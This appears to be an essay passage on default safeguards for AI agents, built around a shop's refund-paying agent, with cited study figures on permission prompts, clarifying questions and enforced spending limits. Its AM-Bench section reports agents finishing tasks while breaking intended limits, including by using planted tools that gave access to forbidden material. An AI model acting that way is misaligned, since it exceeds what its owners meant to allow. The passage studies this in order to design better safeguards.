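A default is what a tool does when nobody has made a choice. Templates are the mildest kind of default, because a file's author can delete any heading. The template in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* has 16 headings, including four for subjects that such files tend to neglect. A model's drafts covered 82.8% of the expected headings with the template and 18.7% without it.

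But a generated file can have the right heading and still lack the rule that belongs under it. In a related test, the researchers compared 278 sections that should have appeared in generated files with what the developers had written. Only 19.4% kept the developer's full meaning, 61.2% kept part of it, and 19.4% were missing. A half-complete section may be worse than an empty one, because a reviewer can at least see that the empty one is incomplete. The test used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. A current model would surely write better sections, but it still could not supply a refund limit that the owner had never chosen.

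Strict permissions protect people who write nothing, but they can tire users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Claude and Codex asked the user to approve actions by default. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. They also found no way to set browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

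Users who face too many prompts often grant too much access, as Michael and Roesner note from earlier research. The commercial alternative is to have a second model review the actions, which saves the user time but gives little insight into that model's decisions. None of the 21 proposals fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement by ordinary software.

A numerical limit handles this trade-off better than a general request for approval. Suppose 40 of the shop's 100 daily complaints end in a refund, and three of those refunds exceed €50. If the tool asks about every refund, the manager gets 40 prompts a day and will soon approve them without reading them. A €50 limit reduces that to three. The payment tool could set the limit to €0 by default, so the agent would pay nothing until the owner changed it. The owner would notice the missing setting when the first customer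 deserved a refund.

### Agents that ask before they act

An agent could also ask the owner for a missing limit, but agents rarely do so unprompted. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks or made them vague. They ran each version with five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows what happened when a part was missing entirely.

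| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept the intended limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs and other context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a goal, agents usually failed to finish, so the user would notice the problem. Without limits, they finished just as often, but every finished run broke a limit the author had intended. The researchers had planted tools that gave access to forbidden material, so the 4.7% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. The agents could also hardly obey limits they had never received. But the owner of the complaints agent would be in the same position, seeing closed complaints and no sign of trouble.

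Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received complete instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. Agents seldom asked about limits because nothing in the task forced them to stop.

The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with the other three harnesses. A tool maker may therefore be able to get an existing model to ask more often by changing the harness.

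Asking clarifying questions works much better as a required step. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent began with an incomplete request and was explicitly told to question a simulated client before writing any code. Two models also did the tasks without asking anything, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

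| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are the share of tasks on which the software passed every test. Asking questions recovered more than half of the drop caused by the incomplete request. But the simulated client answered from a full list of requirements, while a real shop owner may never have thought about late birthday presents. A question can prompt the owner to decide, but the answer may be hasty.

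Guidance could supply the questions, so they wouldn't depend on the agent detecting a gap. Before the first refund, the tool would prompt the owner to set how much the agent may refund per order and per day, and who decides about anything larger. The prompts could be in Hindi or Japanese, so the owner wouldn't have to read a standard in English, although the publisher would need to test each language.

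Asking too many questions would recreate the problem of too many prompts. *CONTRA* (2026) filters questions by generating programs under alternative answers and checking whether the programs behave differently. With the same model, it found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands did. By this test, the shop's tool should ask which reading of "up to €50" the owner intends, because the two readings give different refunds for a broken €60 kettle.

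A model can then turn the owner's answers into rules that software enforces. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote formal specifications from plain-language policies. On one retail benchmark, these specifications scored the same as handwritten ones, with full compliance and a utility score of 42.11%, though they tended to contain unnecessary checks. The benchmark used well-meaning customers, so it did not test whether the specifications would stop someone looking for a loophole. The owner should still try the finished rules on a few old complaints before letting the agent pay anyone.

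### What safer programming languages achieved

Programming languages have been through a similar change. MISRA C has a rule against reading a variable before it has a value, but no tool can determine for every program whether it follows the rule. Java and Rust build a stricter version into the language, so their compilers reject programs that might break the original rule. Beginners in any country who use these languages get this protection without having heard of MISRA.

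Changing how new code is written can have a large effect. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after it mostly left the old code alone and wrote new code in safer languages such as Rust. This is encouraging for defaults in AI tools, because tens of millions of developers start out each year with no old habits or files to convert.

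Rust also has an equivalent of MISRA's deviations. Programmers must use the word `unsafe` to mark code that does something the compiler cannot check, which makes every exception easy to find. An agent platform could likewise block a payment tool from being connected until someone had entered a limit and an approver's name. It could also keep a list of every shop that had switched the limit off.

A compiler can recognise a memory error whatever the program is for, but no platform can tell whether €50 or €500 is the right limit for a particular shop. Built-in checks can make an owner set a limit but can't ensure that it is sensible, and an impatient owner can enter €1,000,000 to get past the screen. The suggested value therefore matters, and somebody has to choose it.

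### When everyone shares a default

That somebody would probably be one of a few large companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members at its launch were all American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. India, which supplies more new developers than any other country, had no company in that tier. A foundation can keep a file format neutral, but a suggested refund limit or a list of forbidden actions is a judgement about how other people should run their businesses.

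But these companies already make such judgements. Starting a payment tool with no limit is also a default, and a dangerous one. The realistic choice is between defaults that companies set privately and defaults that they publish, explain and let outsiders revise. Deployers should be able to change them. Anyone at the shop could lower a limit, but raising it would require a named person's approval.

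When many developers use the same default, they also share its mistakes. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same payment tool, and its daily limit of €500 doesn't count vouchers. Once one customer posts the loophole online, people can exploit it at every shop that same afternoon. A working limit would have capped the shops' combined losses at €5 million a day, but with the loophole there is no cap. If each owner had written a separate limit, many would have made worse mistakes, but a thief would have had to find them one by one.

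If a shared default contains a mistake, the tool maker can correct it for everyone in one update, as long as the default is still in the tool. Text that the tool has pasted into a project's own file is harder to correct. In the study behind the 16-heading template, 40.4% of the instruction files analysed had only one recorded modification. Platforms should therefore keep enforced limits in software they update, and use the file for project-specific instructions. They should also try each new default on a small share of customers first.

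Differences in law are harder to settle centrally. Online customers in the European Union can generally return goods within 14 days without giving a reason, while American federal law gives them no such general right. A default that sends every refund request for an undamaged item to the manager would be sensibly cautious in Ohio, but in Austria it could delay a refund the shop legally owes. Values differ too, as the open-source projects' disagreement about crediting AI shows, and a tool should leave such questions blank and ask.

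One answer is to share the structure and adapt the values to each country. Every country's version would require developers to specify a limit, an approver and a way to handle missing records, while local groups would supply the legal exceptions and examples. These groups also need the power to change the shared structure. For example, the rule that did not suit Japanese text was removed from MISRA C because an engineer who wrote code in Japan saw the draft in time.
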